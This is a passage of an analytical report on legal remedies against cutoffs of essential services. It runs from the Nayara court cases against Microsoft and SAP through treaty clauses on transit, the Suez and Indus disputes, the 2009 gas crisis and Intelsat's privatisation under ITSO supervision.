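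The outage lasted between two and twelve days. It cannot have begun before the EU sanctions, and Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates its start to Monday 28 July. During the outage, Nayara used Rediff, an Indian email provider. Rediff supplied basic email but could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

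Microsoft was also freer to reverse its decision than many providers would be, because it is an American company and the sanctions came from the European Union. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of those sanctions, S&P Global reported. Microsoft could reconsider how far they applied to an Indian contract without defying its home government.

The court could do nothing about the refinery's other suppliers either. Ship owners wanted to end their contracts, and Nayara had to cut production because it lacked storage for its fuel, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

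### Nayara and SAP

SAP, the German business software group, had less freedom to act because it is based in the European Union and must follow its rules. On 24 July 2025 its Indian subsidiary cut off Nayara's support. The refinery kept the software, which it had already installed under a perpetual licence, but lost access to the support portal, updates, security patches, technical experts and the keys needed to install the software on new machines or alter it. Nayara said it could not adapt its systems to changes in India's goods and services tax that took effect that September.

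Nayara sued SAP India and asked for an immediate order restoring everything. It argued that two Indian companies had made the contract under Indian law for services in India. SAP India replied that the support came partly from Germany, and relied on a European rule that requires EU companies to use their "best efforts" to stop subsidiaries elsewhere from undermining the sanctions. Its counsel told the court that staff would risk jail in Germany, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

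In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* (Bansal, 2025), the judge declined on 23 September 2025 to make an order before SAP had filed a reply. The decision was based on a first reading of the sanctions and the support agreement. Under the agreement, employees across the SAP group and outside contractors would provide the support. The agreement also disclaimed liability if export laws, including trade sanctions, forced SAP to suspend the support.

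A different judge, Vikas Mahajan, granted the interim order on 21 September 2026 and told SAP India to restore the support Nayara had before the cutoff. Legal 500's *Cross-Border Sanctions, Domestic Contracts* (2026) sets out his reasons. Indian law governed the contract, and an Indian court treats foreign law as a fact that the party relying on it must prove with expert evidence. SAP had submitted legal opinions but had not properly established its experts' qualifications, and nobody had tested the opinions in court. SAP's sanctions clause was in a separate agreement covering a few parts of the software. The clause required notice and a sanction lasting at least six months, but SAP had stopped the support six days after the sanctions.

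The contracts did not confine SAP's work to Germany, and the judge thought it "highly improbable" that SAP could not route support through centres outside the European Union, according to Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026). Extra cost or difficulty did not excuse the company. He responded to the threat of prosecution in Germany by saying that the order applied only to SAP India, according to Mint's *What the Nayara vs SAP ruling means for Indian contracts*.

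That answer is weaker in practice than in law. If engineers in another country have to open the portal or issue the keys, an order against the Indian company works only if someone else in the group cooperates. The best-efforts rule is meant to make the German parent discourage that cooperation. SAP can still present evidence at trial that every lawful way of providing the support runs through the Union, which Legal 500 notes could change the result.

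SAP India appealed in October. The appeal judges left the order in place for now, and the next hearing is due on 11 January 2027, according to Amar Ujala's *रूसी कंपनी से संबंध पर प्रतिबंध* (2026). Nayara has also asked the EU's General Court to annul its listing, which would remove the cause of the dispute.

The interim order came 424 days after the cutoff. It can stop further losses, but Nayara would have to recover earlier losses through damages. A fast decision in Nayara's favour was hard to get because it seemed at first that both the sanctions and the contract might protect SAP.

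### Contracts that help the provider

The order against SAP does not protect every Indian customer. The Gauhati High Court, in north-east India, refused to interfere when a bank would not process a payment connected with Iran. The court accepted that foreign sanctions were not Indian law, but the customer's banking documents expressly incorporated American and European sanctions. Legal 500 concludes that an Indian court will enforce a clear sanctions clause as part of the contract, so a provider can reserve the right to cut off service by including one.

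Cancellation terms also affect whether a court can order a supplier to deliver. SAP argued that the court could not compel performance because the agreements could be ended. The judge replied that this rule mainly concerns contracts that a party may cancel at will, and SAP needed a specified cause. A customer whose provider may cancel at any time would have a harder case. Legal 500 expects some suppliers to respond by charging more for the risk or shortening the periods between renewals, and a court can order less service under a shorter contract.

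Nayara's size probably helped as well. When the judge weighed the harm, he took the refinery to supply about 8% of India's energy needs. S&P Global gives 8% as its share of Indian refining capacity, which is much less than 8% of the country's energy. By either measure, a small business that lost the same software would have had a weaker claim of harm.

### When the servers are abroad

The suppliers in the French and Dutch cases could deliver from inside the court's territory without help from their parent companies. Walmart's Canadian subsidiary and the Dutch software company Exact could too.

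A supplier that runs its service on servers abroad may have only a sales office in the customer's country. A court there can fine that office, seize its bank account or replace its directors. But an administrator who took over the office would have its sales contracts and could not log in to the servers.

Fines are also limited by what the provider owns within the court's reach. Suppose the provider in the earlier example has 15 million euros of property and unpaid customer bills in the country. A daily penalty of 100,000 euros would use that up in 150 days, but delivery would cost 20 million. Unless the provider expects to lose enough future business there to cover the difference, it can abandon the office and lose less than it would by delivering. Raising the penalty to a million a day would only use up the 15 million sooner.

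To collect more, the customer has to take its judgment to a country where the provider has other assets. EuroChem North-West-2 tried this after its contractors suspended work on a Russian project because of the 2022 sanctions. It brought a Russian judgment to the Bombay High Court and asked for an interim freeze on assets. The court refused in June 2026, questioning the Russian court's jurisdiction and noting that the parties had agreed to arbitrate in London. Even a successful claim would have brought EuroChem money but not the work itself.

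Many services depend partly on the customer's own equipment and partly on a remote supplier. Nayara could keep running its SAP programs on its own machines but got the patches and keys from elsewhere, so a court order had to cover only the patches and keys. If cloud services were operated locally, a judge could control more of the service. Where the servers have to stay abroad, a customer can ask for keys, a current copy of its data, and staff in its own country who know the system. Legal 500 advises getting these before a dispute starts. A judge can then order the supplier's local subsidiary to hand over the keys and data or let the staff keep working, and neither requires permission from the parent company's government.

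## Treaty clauses on equal access and uninterrupted service

A Delhi court can give orders to SAP's Indian subsidiary, but not to the European Union, whose sanctions led to the cutoff. Treaty clauses can bind the government of a provider's home state or of a state that controls a route the dependent party needs. Most such clauses concern canals, rivers, pipelines and cables, which governments have bargained over since the nineteenth century.

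### What the clauses promise

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), has the non-discrimination clause with the widest membership. Under Article V, goods on their way to or from another member may cross a member's territory by the most convenient international routes. The transit state may not distinguish between goods by origin, destination, owner or the flag of the ship. It may charge for transport and administration but may not levy customs duties on goods in transit. The right of passage matters as much as equal treatment, because a state bound only to treat everybody equally could close a route to everybody. Treaties on satellite organisations contain similar duties of equal access.

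The *Energy Charter Treaty* of 1994 adds a continuity clause for pipelines and power lines. Under Article 7(6), when a dispute arises over energy in transit, the transit state may not interrupt or reduce the existing flow until a conciliation procedure ends. It also may not let a company it controls do so, or order a private company to do so. The parties can agree otherwise in a contract, and the conciliator can allow an interruption.

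Conciliation starts only after the parties have exhausted any remedies they had already agreed on. The Energy Charter's secretary-general then has 30 days to appoint a conciliator, who has 90 days to bring the two sides to an agreement. If that fails, the conciliator sets an interim tariff and other terms for up to 12 months. The negotiators intended these interim terms to keep energy flowing while the parties argued about the price.

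The Convention of Constantinople, which nine powers signed in October 1888, opens the Suez Canal to merchant ships and warships of every flag "in time of war as in time of peace" and forbids any state to blockade it. Article X allows Egypt to take measures for its defence, but Article XI bars those measures from interfering with free use of the canal.

Telecommunications has a much weaker rule. Article 34 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for the sector, lets a member state cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws. Article 35 lets it suspend international service altogether, or only with certain countries, provided that it immediately notifies the other members through the secretary-general. It needs no particular reason, and members accept no responsibility to users for damages.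 Because the notice can arrive at the same moment as the cutoff, a dependent state may have no advance warning. A member can also end these obligations by leaving the Union on one year's notice.

The Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, gives India the use of three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and obliges it to "let flow" the three western ones to Pakistan, except for listed uses such as households, some farming and hydroelectric power. Neither country can end the treaty alone, because Article XII keeps it in force until both governments ratify another treaty that ends it. Its articles also contain no security exception, so on paper it is a very strong guarantee.

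### Thirty years at Suez

During the war of 1948, Egypt began to search ships in the Suez Canal and seize cargo bound for Israel, and it continued after the two states signed an armistice in February 1949. Egypt invoked its right of self-defence and argued that the armistice had not ended the state of war. Israel was not a party to the 1888 convention, so it took its complaint to the United Nations Security Council.

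The Council rejected Egypt's argument on 1 September 1951, two and a half years after the armistice. In Resolution 95 it reasoned that the armistice was permanent, so neither side could claim to be actively at war or to need searches for self-defence. It called on Egypt to end the restrictions on commercial ships and goods, wherever they were bound. Eight members voted in favour, none against, and China, India and the Soviet Union abstained.

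Egypt did not comply. The Soviet Union vetoed a further resolution in March 1954, and that September Egypt seized an Israeli freighter, the Bat Galim, at the southern end of the canal. Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956 and fought a war over it against Britain, France and Israel. In April 1957 it declared that it would respect the 1888 convention, but it still kept Israeli ships out. The war of June 1967 closed the canal to everyone for eight years.

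Under an agreement of September 1975, Egypt let non-military cargo to and from Israel through the reopened Suez Canal. The peace treaty of March 1979 then gave Israeli ships free passage on the basis of the 1888 convention, and the freighter Ashdod sailed through on 30 April, almost 28 years after Resolution 95. The convention had not kept the canal open to Israel, but it shaped the settlement because negotiators could apply an existing rule instead of designing a special privilege. Israel obtained passage because it made peace with Egypt and agreed to return the Sinai peninsula.

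### Two weeks without Russian gas

The hardest test of the Energy Charter's continuity clause came in January 2009. The Russian company Gazprom and the Ukrainian company Naftogaz could not agree on Ukraine's debts or a new gas price, and on 1 January Gazprom stopped supplying gas for Ukraine's own use. About four fifths of Russia's gas exports to the European Union crossed Ukraine in the same pipeline system. Gazprom accused Ukraine of taking gas meant for Europe, which Ukraine denied, and on 7 January the flow to Europe stopped altogether. Bulgaria and Slovakia, which had few other sources, were among the countries hit hardest. Gas began to flow again on 20 January, after the Russian and Ukrainian prime ministers settled the price.

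This was close to the kind of dispute for which the negotiators had written Article 7(6), yet neither government used the conciliation procedure. Part of the problem was that the clause binds the transit state, Ukraine, and does not clearly cover a supplier that stops sending gas into the pipeline. Russia had also signed the treaty without ratifying it, although it was applying it provisionally. Each side blamed the other for closing the valves. Only readings from the metering stations on both sides of the border could show who was right, and the European Union did not send monitors there until the gas had stopped.

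The timetable was another weakness. The cutoff to Europe lasted 13 days, but the secretary-general would have had 30 days just to appoint a conciliator. The duty to keep the gas flowing applies from the start, regardless of this delay, but a company or government that ignores it risks only an adverse finding months later, by which time the two sides will probably have made a deal.

The clause did not keep the gas flowing, nobody obtained a ruling on it, and the settlement, a pair of ten-year commercial contracts, seems to reflect little of it. In August 2009 Russia announced that it would not ratify the treaty. The transit contract had more effect. In February 2018 arbitrators in Stockholm awarded Naftogaz about $4.6 billion because Gazprom had sent less gas through Ukraine than agreed. In December 2019, nearly eleven years after the contract began, Gazprom paid the balance after deductions,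 about $2.9 billion with interest.

### Security exceptions

A state may have a legal right to close a route, because many economic treaties contain a security exception that releases a state from its duties when it invokes essential security interests. GATT's Article XXI allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The article has separate headings for nuclear materials and for arms and military supplies. The Energy Charter Treaty has a similar exception, but measures taken under it may not be disguised restrictions on transit.

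The words "which it considers" leave open who decides whether the exception applies. If the state invoking it is the only judge, Article V does not protect anyone a neighbour wants to cut off. Governments argued about this for about seventy years before a panel ruled on it in a case Ukraine brought against Russia.

From 1 January 2016, Russia let Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan cross its territory only if they entered from Belarus, and it required cargo seals and driver registration cards. In July it extended the rules to goods for Kyrgyzstan and banned the transit of some goods. Ukraine complained to the WTO in September. Russia replied that it had acted because of an emergency that began in 2014, and that the panel had no power to review its decision.

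In *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, published in April 2019, the panel rejected Russia's claim that it alone could judge whether its security measures were justified, but decided the case in Russia's favour. It held that the existence of an emergency is a question of fact. An emergency means armed conflict or something near it, such as a grave crisis or general instability around a state, and ordinary political or economic quarrels do not qualify. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had met this standard since 2014. A state may largely define its own essential security interests, but it must state them in good faith, and with more precision the further the emergency is from war. The measures must also be plausibly connected to those interests, and the panel thought that Russia's restrictions on traffic across a tense border were.

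Thirty-nine months after the restrictions began, Article V had not kept the route open, and Ukraine's goods still had to take a longer one. The panel remarked that in normal times Ukraine would have appeared to have a good case under the article. Because the exception applied, however, the panel did not find a breach. Neither side appealed.

The reasoning gives some protection to a dependent whose neighbour invokes "security" in a trade dispute. In 2020 a WTO panel found no plausible link between Saudi Arabia's security interests and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster of Qatari sports channels. Two years later panels rejected the American argument that an emergency justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. But the United States appealed, and the rulings did not become binding because the WTO's appeals body had lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. The protection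 is weakest in a serious conflict, when a dependent has most reason to fear a cutoff.

### Suspending a treaty, and countermeasures

If a treaty has no security exception, a government that wants to stop performing it must rely on general international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the main grounds, and courts apply most of them as customary law even to states that never joined, such as India. A state may suspend a treaty if its text allows that or the other parties agree. It may also do so if the other side commits a material breach, by repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify suspension, but only if the parties did not foresee it, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically alters the duties still to be performed. The convention normally requires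 three months' notice.

A state takes a countermeasure when it temporarily breaks a duty to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. The treaty stays in force. Under rules that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001, the state must first call on the other to stop and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not violate fundamental human rights, and it must still follow any agreed procedure for settling the dispute. Cutting off an essential service is hard to justify under these limits because the harm to users is often irreversible.

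The International Court of Justice applied both sets of rules to a shared river in the 1997 Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia had then diverted most of the river's water into its own works. The court held that Hungary had no right to stop work or end the treaty, and that the diversion was too drastic to be a lawful countermeasure. The Express Tribune's *Indus Waters Treaty at the crossroads*, a Pakistani opinion piece, relies on the ruling against Hungary as a precedent against India.

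### The Indus treaty "in abeyance"

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India announced it would hold the Indus treaty "in abeyance with immediate effect" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no provision for abeyance. Both states had honoured it since 1960 despite three wars, and it secures water for 80% of Pakistan's farms, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026).

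A court of arbitration was already hearing a case under the treaty. Pakistan had requested the court on 19 August 2016 to settle a dispute over the design of two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishanganga and Ratle. Six weeks later, India asked for a neutral expert, an engineer whom the treaty provides for technical questions, to consider much the same points. The World Bank, which had brokered the treaty and helps make the appointments, paused both requests that December and lifted the pause only in 2022. The court confirmed its jurisdiction in July 2023, nearly seven years after Pakistan's request, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) recounts. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague, serves as the court's secretariat.

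India has boycotted the court and calls it illegal. Article IX lets either government request a court once negotiations have failed or stalled, so it is doubtful that awards bind only when both states have agreed to the tribunal's constitution, as ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) reports. India has a better argument in another paragraph of Article IX, which keeps a question away from a court while a neutral expert is dealing with it. According to Khan's *The river in between* (2026), the World Bank warned in 2022 that running the two procedures together posed "practical and legal challenges". The court considered India's objections and unanimously rejected them, and Pakistan had requested the court before India requested the neutral expert.

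After the abeyance, the court held on 27 June 2025 that a government cannot end a case against it by suspending the treaty on which the case depends. Under the treaty, the court decides all questions about its own competence, and under customary law, events after a case begins cannot remove jurisdiction. Without this rule, a defendant could escape any arbitration clause by suspending the treaty that contains it.

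The court held hearings on the treaty's status in April 2026 and issued its award on 31 August. India filed no arguments, so the judges took its position from letters and public statements. They found that no rule lets a state suspend a treaty on the basis of sovereignty alone. India had also complained that Pakistan refused to renegotiate, but the treaty does not require either side to negotiate changes, and the court found evidence that Pakistan had been willing to talk. Pakistan's objections to Indian dams did not breach the treaty either, since it provides a procedure for making them.

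The Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) presents a legal case for India, suggesting that Pakistan committed a material breach by setting up the arbitration court before a dispute had properly arisen, which bypassed an essential safeguard. The court found no basis for treating Pakistan's use of dispute settlement as a breach.

India's most serious ground was its accusation of terrorism. The court held that even if the accusation were true, Pakistan would not have materially breached the treaty, because the treaty deals only with the use of the rivers and the alleged terrorism had not kept India from building power plants on them. The states deliberately limited the treaty to water, and if either side could have suspended it over a security dispute, it would have lapsed in the first war. A government could still fairly object that this ties it to a neighbour whatever that neighbour does.

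India also cited population growth, energy needs, new dam technology and climate change. The court found that such changes were foreseeable in 1960, were not central to the parties' consent, or did not radically alter India's duties. It found no armed conflict between the two states at the time of the award, and thought the treaty would continue during one anyway. It also found that the abeyance could not be a lawful countermeasure, because it would have impaired India's human rights obligations, made performance hard to resume and disabled the procedure for settling disputes.

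The court considered the risk that a ruling would come too late. India's schedule showed that it would finish most of the concrete work at the 850-megawatt Ratle plant before the neutral expert ruled on the design, which he is due to do by July 2027. Because removing reinforced concrete afterwards would be very costly, the court ordered India not to build the dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after his decision. It also required India to report schedule changes, and refused two other measures Pakistan had requested.

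India rejected the award the same day and said it would have no effect on its projects. In September it dismissed a letter that Pakistan had circulated to the Security Council. On 20 November 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in India's position, according to Republic World's *‘Absolutely No Change’*.

Most of the water has kept flowing, largely because India cannot stop it. The German broadcaster DW described the suspension in 2025 as "theoretical", with no sign that India had restricted the flow. Krishnan (2026), in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, quotes two South Asia analysts, D'Souza and Sinha, who say India lacks the dams, canals and storage to hold back the western rivers and would need years or decades to build them. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) also reports that India can use little more of the water without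 reservoirs.

Pakistan's complaints are mainly about timing. Its officials have reported unusual swings in the flow, and the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News, in *Indian water aggression as Chenab River flow drops by 53,000 cusecs* (2026), blamed Indian dams for a one-day drop of 53,000 cubic feet per second in August. The figure is unconfirmed, and a single day's drop does not show a lasting diversion. But a dam too small to divert a river can still temporarily hold back some of its water, which can hurt farmers at sowing time.

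India could stop the treaty's cooperative services immediately because doing so required no construction. The treaty provides for regular exchanges of river data and a meeting of the two states' commissioners at least once a year. In August 2025, India sent flood warnings to Pakistan through its diplomats, bypassing the commissioners. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) describes the treaty as legally in force but increasingly dysfunctional. The award established that India had no right to suspend the treaty, but it had not restored those services by late 2026. India has meanwhile sped up work on other dams on the Chenab, according to Ranjan's *India and Pakistan's water treaty was active for more than six decades*, so the physical limits on what India can do will gradually loosen.

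### Harm by the day, rulings by the year

Pakistan received its ruling on the abeyance after 495 days, which was quick because the court already existed and had confirmed its jurisdiction. A state that first had to set up a court might spend years on appointments alone, as Pakistan did after 2016. A dependent that loses 2 million euros a day, like the firm in the earlier example, would lose 990 million euros in 495 days, and the ruling would then give it only the right to have the service back.

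Damages do not solve this easily. A state that loses a case owes reparation, but a foreign court can rarely seize its property to collect. Money also comes too late for a dependent that has since gone bankrupt or has gone without heating in January, as many households in Bulgaria did in 2009.

Interim orders shorten the wait, and the Ratle order shows how a court can use them to stop a government from changing the situation before the final ruling. But they still take months and depend on the government's obedience. Article 7(6) is better designed in one respect, because the duty to keep the flow going applies automatically. A state that wants to interrupt it has to ask first, and so bears the delay. The clause's weakness is that a government has to obey it when tension is greatest, before anyone can force it to.

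### What a breach costs

Defenders of treaty clauses reply that a breach has diplomatic consequences even if no court can enforce the ruling. Siddiqa, a defence analyst whom Krishnan quotes, thinks the award gives Pakistan a "moral edge" and that India will struggle to justify its position abroad because it has accepted international rulings in other disputes. Ranjan compares the award with the 2016 ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. China still refuses to recognise that ruling, but the Philippines has used it to win support from other governments.

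The argument has some force. In the earlier example, a cutoff would be worth 50 million euros to the government but cost it 45 million in lost revenue, retaliation and likely penalties, so a further 6 million in damage to its reputation would be enough to prevent the cutoff. The Indus treaty lasted 65 years, including several wars in which each side had reasons to abandon it, and this may be partly because neither side could lawfully leave. Even in 2025, India did not formally terminate the treaty.

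It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because India lacked the dams to use the water and Pakistan has repeatedly said that it would treat any diversion of its share as an act of war. The threat of damage to its reputation also has little effect on a government that believes its national security is at stake, because it values the gain at far more than 50 million euros. D'Souza argues in Krishnan's article that nothing changes materially for India, and the government's statements up to November support her view.

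The consequences of a breach depend partly on whether other states are willing to act. Egypt could ignore Resolution 95 because the Soviet Union vetoed the next step. Under WTO law, by contrast, the winner of a case can ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits from a losing state that does not comply. This remedy favours large economies. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on its online gambling firms, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending up to 21 million dollars a year in protection for American intellectual property. The WTO gave formal permission in 2013, but Antigua did not retaliate and the United States did not open its market.

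## Binding a private satellite company through a treaty

Treaties usually bind only states, but in 2001 the member states of a global satellite organisation tried to bind a company as well. They transferred their satellites to a private firm, Intelsat, which signed an agreement to keep serving every country. They also kept a small intergovernmental body to hold the company to that promise.

### From treaty organisation to private company

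INTELSAT, the international satellite organisation, grew out of agreements that the United States and its allies made in 1964, and 85 states made it permanent in 1971. *Communication Breakdown?*, a legal study of its privatisation (Katkin 2005), describes how INTELSAT's rules protected countries that depended on it. Its main task was to offer satellite capacity to all areas of the world without discrimination, and it had to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use. It was also immune from its members' national laws and trade policies, so Washington could not simply order it to drop a customer.

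The equal rates helped end the arrangement, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025), which proposes the early organisation as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper argues that competition from private satellites and undersea cables forced INTELSAT to cut its prices in rich countries, and that its own rules then required it to cut them everywhere. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to win over developing countries with satellites. In 2000 Congress passed a law requiring privatisation, and on 18 July 2001 the organisation transferred its satellites to the new company. The company started with over 200 shareholders from more than 145 countries, SpaceNews reported, but in January 2005 a group of private investors bought it for $5 billion, including $2 billion of debt.

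Many poor countries had no other international connection and did not want to depend on the market or on American trade policy. To reassure them, the members kept the old treaty organisation under a new acronym, ITSO. It owned no satellites, and in 2005, according to Katkin, it had four professional employees and an office inside Intelsat's headquarters.

### The treaty and the agreement with the company

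The three core principles of the amended treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), require the company to maintain global coverage and connections between all regions, serve the "lifeline" customers who depend on it most, and give non-discriminatory access to its system. Article XI obliges all member states to take the actions required for the company to follow these principles. The United States is a member, so an American order to cut off a country would breach the treaty. This obligation is the only part of the arrangement that binds the company's home state.

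Intelsat made its own promise in the Public Services Agreement, which it signed with ITSO on the day of the transfer. ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (c)(ii)* (2018) reproduces the text. Under Article 2, Intelsat fails in its duties if it denies full access to any country that wants the service "on any ground other than a commercial basis". Intelsat would therefore be in breach if it dropped a country for political reasons, which is more than most commercial contracts promise. Under Article 3, if a non-commercial dispute arises with a customer, Intelsat must use its best efforts to keep serving that customer until the dispute is over.

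Article 2 also makes Intelsat subject to national law. If a law prevents the company from meeting its duties, it must report this to ITSO and do what it can, within that law, to limit the harm. Intelsat would therefore breach the agreement if it decided on its own to cut off service for political reasons, but probably not if its home state ordered the cutoff.

Enforcement is weak even against the company. Only ITSO and Intelsat have rights under the agreement, so a country that lost its service would need ITSO to act for it. ITSO and Intelsat must first negotiate and then go to arbitration in Washington. Arbitrators can declare Intelsat in default and order a remedy, but Intelsat may choose any reasonable way to provide it, and the order may not unduly impair its commercial flexibility. They can award damages only for harm to the financial interests of ITSO or Intelsat. If a small island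 state lost its telephone links, Intelsat would owe almost no damages, because the loss to ITSO would be tiny.

### The lifeline contracts

Dependent users got stronger rights from separate lifeline contracts that they signed directly with Intelsat. Sixty-nine countries qualified because they had a yearly income per person below $755 or fewer than three telephone lines per 100 inhabitants. Another 41 countries and locations qualified for some or all of their traffic because they had no affordable alternative. A country that lost every other international link through war or an earthquake could get temporary protection, normally for up to six months.

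Intelsat promised these customers that it would not raise their rates above the 2001 level until 2013, while they had to commit for only a year at a time. A customer could take Intelsat to arbitration without waiting for ITSO, which could advise on the case but not bring it. The promise cost Intelsat little. Katkin cites figures from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for 1997 and 1998 showing that routes no other carrier served brought in only $19 million of the $263 million that INTELSAT services earned on connections with the United States.

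The contracts had expired by about 2022, and ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) recommends new measures to ensure that the company still serves lifeline customers. The treaty still contains that duty, but no country now has a contract that sets its price or gives it a claim of its own.

### American sanctions

Privatisation ended Intelsat's immunity from national law, and some critics feared that the United States would use the satellites as a weapon. In 2005 the United States had trade sanctions against about a dozen countries. North Korea, Sudan and Zimbabwe were among them and also qualified for lifeline contracts. Intelsat went on serving every member country, because the US Treasury exempted ordinary telecommunications from the sanctions and Congress had done the same for Cuba. In Zimbabwe's case, however, the exemption did not allow companies to lease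 satellite capacity to people on the sanctions list.

Katkin concluded that the risk to global connections was remote, since any attempt to change these rules would meet political obstacles, including American membership of the WTO. He also quoted the legal scholar Francis Lyall, who was more worried and asked how an American court would treat an arbitration award in ITSO's favour if Congress had passed a law against the service. The court would probably follow Congress, because in American law a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty.

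Katkin's forecast has held so far, in that the exemptions kept the service running. But the exemptions are permission from the government most able to order a cutoff, like the licence that let Adobe return to Venezuela. Neither the treaty nor the agreement with Intelsat created them.

### Licences and orbital positions

The members also had leverage over the company through its satellites' orbital positions. These satellites stay above fixed points on the equator, and a government must register their positions and radio frequencies with the ITU. In 2001 the members transferred their registrations to the United States and the United Kingdom, which license Intelsat to use them. The treaty calls these positions the members' Common Heritage.

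In February 2008, at ITSO's request, the FCC added a condition to Intelsat's licences that no successor could take over without accepting the duties in the Public Services Agreement. ITSO had also asked for a lien, a guarantee or some similar security over certain satellites in case Intelsat went bankrupt.

A treaty amendment went further by restricting who can replace the company. If the company gives up an orbital position, uses it in ways the treaty does not allow or declares bankruptcy, the licensing states may authorise only operators that have signed a public services agreement with ITSO. The members approved the amendment in March 2007, but two-thirds of them had to ratify it. Ratifications by Nepal and Sri Lanka in October 2016 met that threshold, and the amendment took effect on 16 January 2017.

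In June 2015 ITSO's director general told members that the orbital position at 178 degrees east had unexpectedly been lost. On 12 January 2017, four days before the amendment took effect, the United States asked the ITU to delete the registration at 177 degrees east.

The amendment gives ITSO a position in orbit without a satellite in it. If Intelsat stopped serving a country, service would not resume until a new operator moved a satellite into place or built one, and building one usually takes years. The position can also lapse, because the ITU deletes frequencies that stay out of use for more than three years. The amendment is useful against a company that neglects its duties over a long period, or a buyer that wants the positions without the duties, but it would do little for a customer in the first weeks after a cutoff.

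In 2018 the director general proposed a model agreement for other operators with a stronger sanction. ITSO could end the agreement by written notice, and the operator would have to stop using the orbital position within 60 days. An operator that objected would have to start arbitration itself within 30 days, but could keep the position until the ruling. ITSO, which suffers no damages itself, would no longer have to prove them. The operator would still benefit from the delay during arbitration. In October 2025 ITSO's working group was still recommending that members adopt the model.

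### How the supervisor ran out of money

Money that the old organisation had set aside before the transfer funded ITSO for its first twelve years, and from 2013 Intelsat had to pay. Under the agreement, the heads of ITSO and Intelsat negotiate the yearly amount "in good faith", based on what ITSO spent in those twelve years. The agreement sets a maximum of $1.8 million a year in 2013 dollars and no minimum.

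This arrangement worked for six years, under two three-year deals. Then, according to ITSO, Intelsat refused to use the formula and picked a much lower amount, which also fell short of the budget the member states had approved. Around the same time or earlier, Intelsat stopped providing some of the information ITSO needed to judge its performance.

ITSO started arbitration in late 2019. It had a contingency fund for disputes, which the old organisation had endowed with $500,000. Intelsat owed one payment in 2013 to bring the fund to about $620,000, but ITSO had agreed to defer it until a dispute arose, so Intelsat paid only when the arbitration began. ITSO's 2018 report gives the fund as $700,000, which is inconsistent with the $620,000 figure. On either figure, the fund gave ITSO less than its maximum annual budget to spend on a case against a company that investors had valued in billions.

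Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in the United States in May 2020, and the arbitration never reached a final ruling. ITSO's working group writes as if ITSO would have won, which nobody can now check, and its document is partly an argument for more money. But the document makes both sides' interests clear. ITSO had to borrow from some of its member states to survive Intelsat's bankruptcy and had not repaid them by October 2025.

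During the bankruptcy, Intelsat also argued that the whole agreement was an executory contract, meaning that both sides still had duties to perform. American law lets a bankrupt company reject such a contract, leaving the other side to claim damages alongside the other creditors. If Intelsat had succeeded, it would have escaped both the payments to ITSO and the promise to serve every country.

ITSO's working group has collected the arguments against treating the agreement as an ordinary contract. Intelsat has no right to end the agreement, which lasts as long as the treaty does. ITSO owes Intelsat nothing that could count as an obligation in return, and 143 governments, not the two signatories, settled the terms. The same man signed for both sides, first as director general of the old organisation and then as chief executive of the new company. Intelsat had arguments too, since the ordinary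 law of the District of Columbia governs the agreement, which describes the public duties as given in exchange for the satellites. That exchange may help ITSO more, because Intelsat received the satellites in 2001 and only its own duties remain.

The court never decided the question. Intelsat left bankruptcy in February 2022 with the agreement still in force, which ITSO attributes to the treaty and the 2008 licence condition. Katkin had predicted in 2005 that the duties to lifeline users would survive a bankruptcy, partly because bankruptcy does not by itself end a contract. But that rule mainly stops the other party from ending the contract, and does not remove the bankrupt company's power to reject it. Katkin also argued that the FCC would have to approve any transfer of the licences and should insist on the duties, and this argument has held up better.

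ITSO's complaints concern money and information, not a country's loss of service. The dispute therefore tested ITSO's ability to supervise Intelsat, and member states might have given ITSO more support against a political cutoff. But a supervisor that cannot pay for arbitration can do little to deter a company. In the earlier calculation of whether a cutoff is worthwhile, Intelsat's penalty and the chance of its enforcement would both have been close to zero.

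### The new owner

SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, agreed in April 2024 to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion and completed the purchase in July 2025, according to ITSO (2026). The FCC confirmed that SES would be subject to the treaty, the agreement and the licence conditions. The United Kingdom had not yet done so by October 2025. Intelsat had meanwhile begun to pay ITSO in monthly instalments instead of twice a year.

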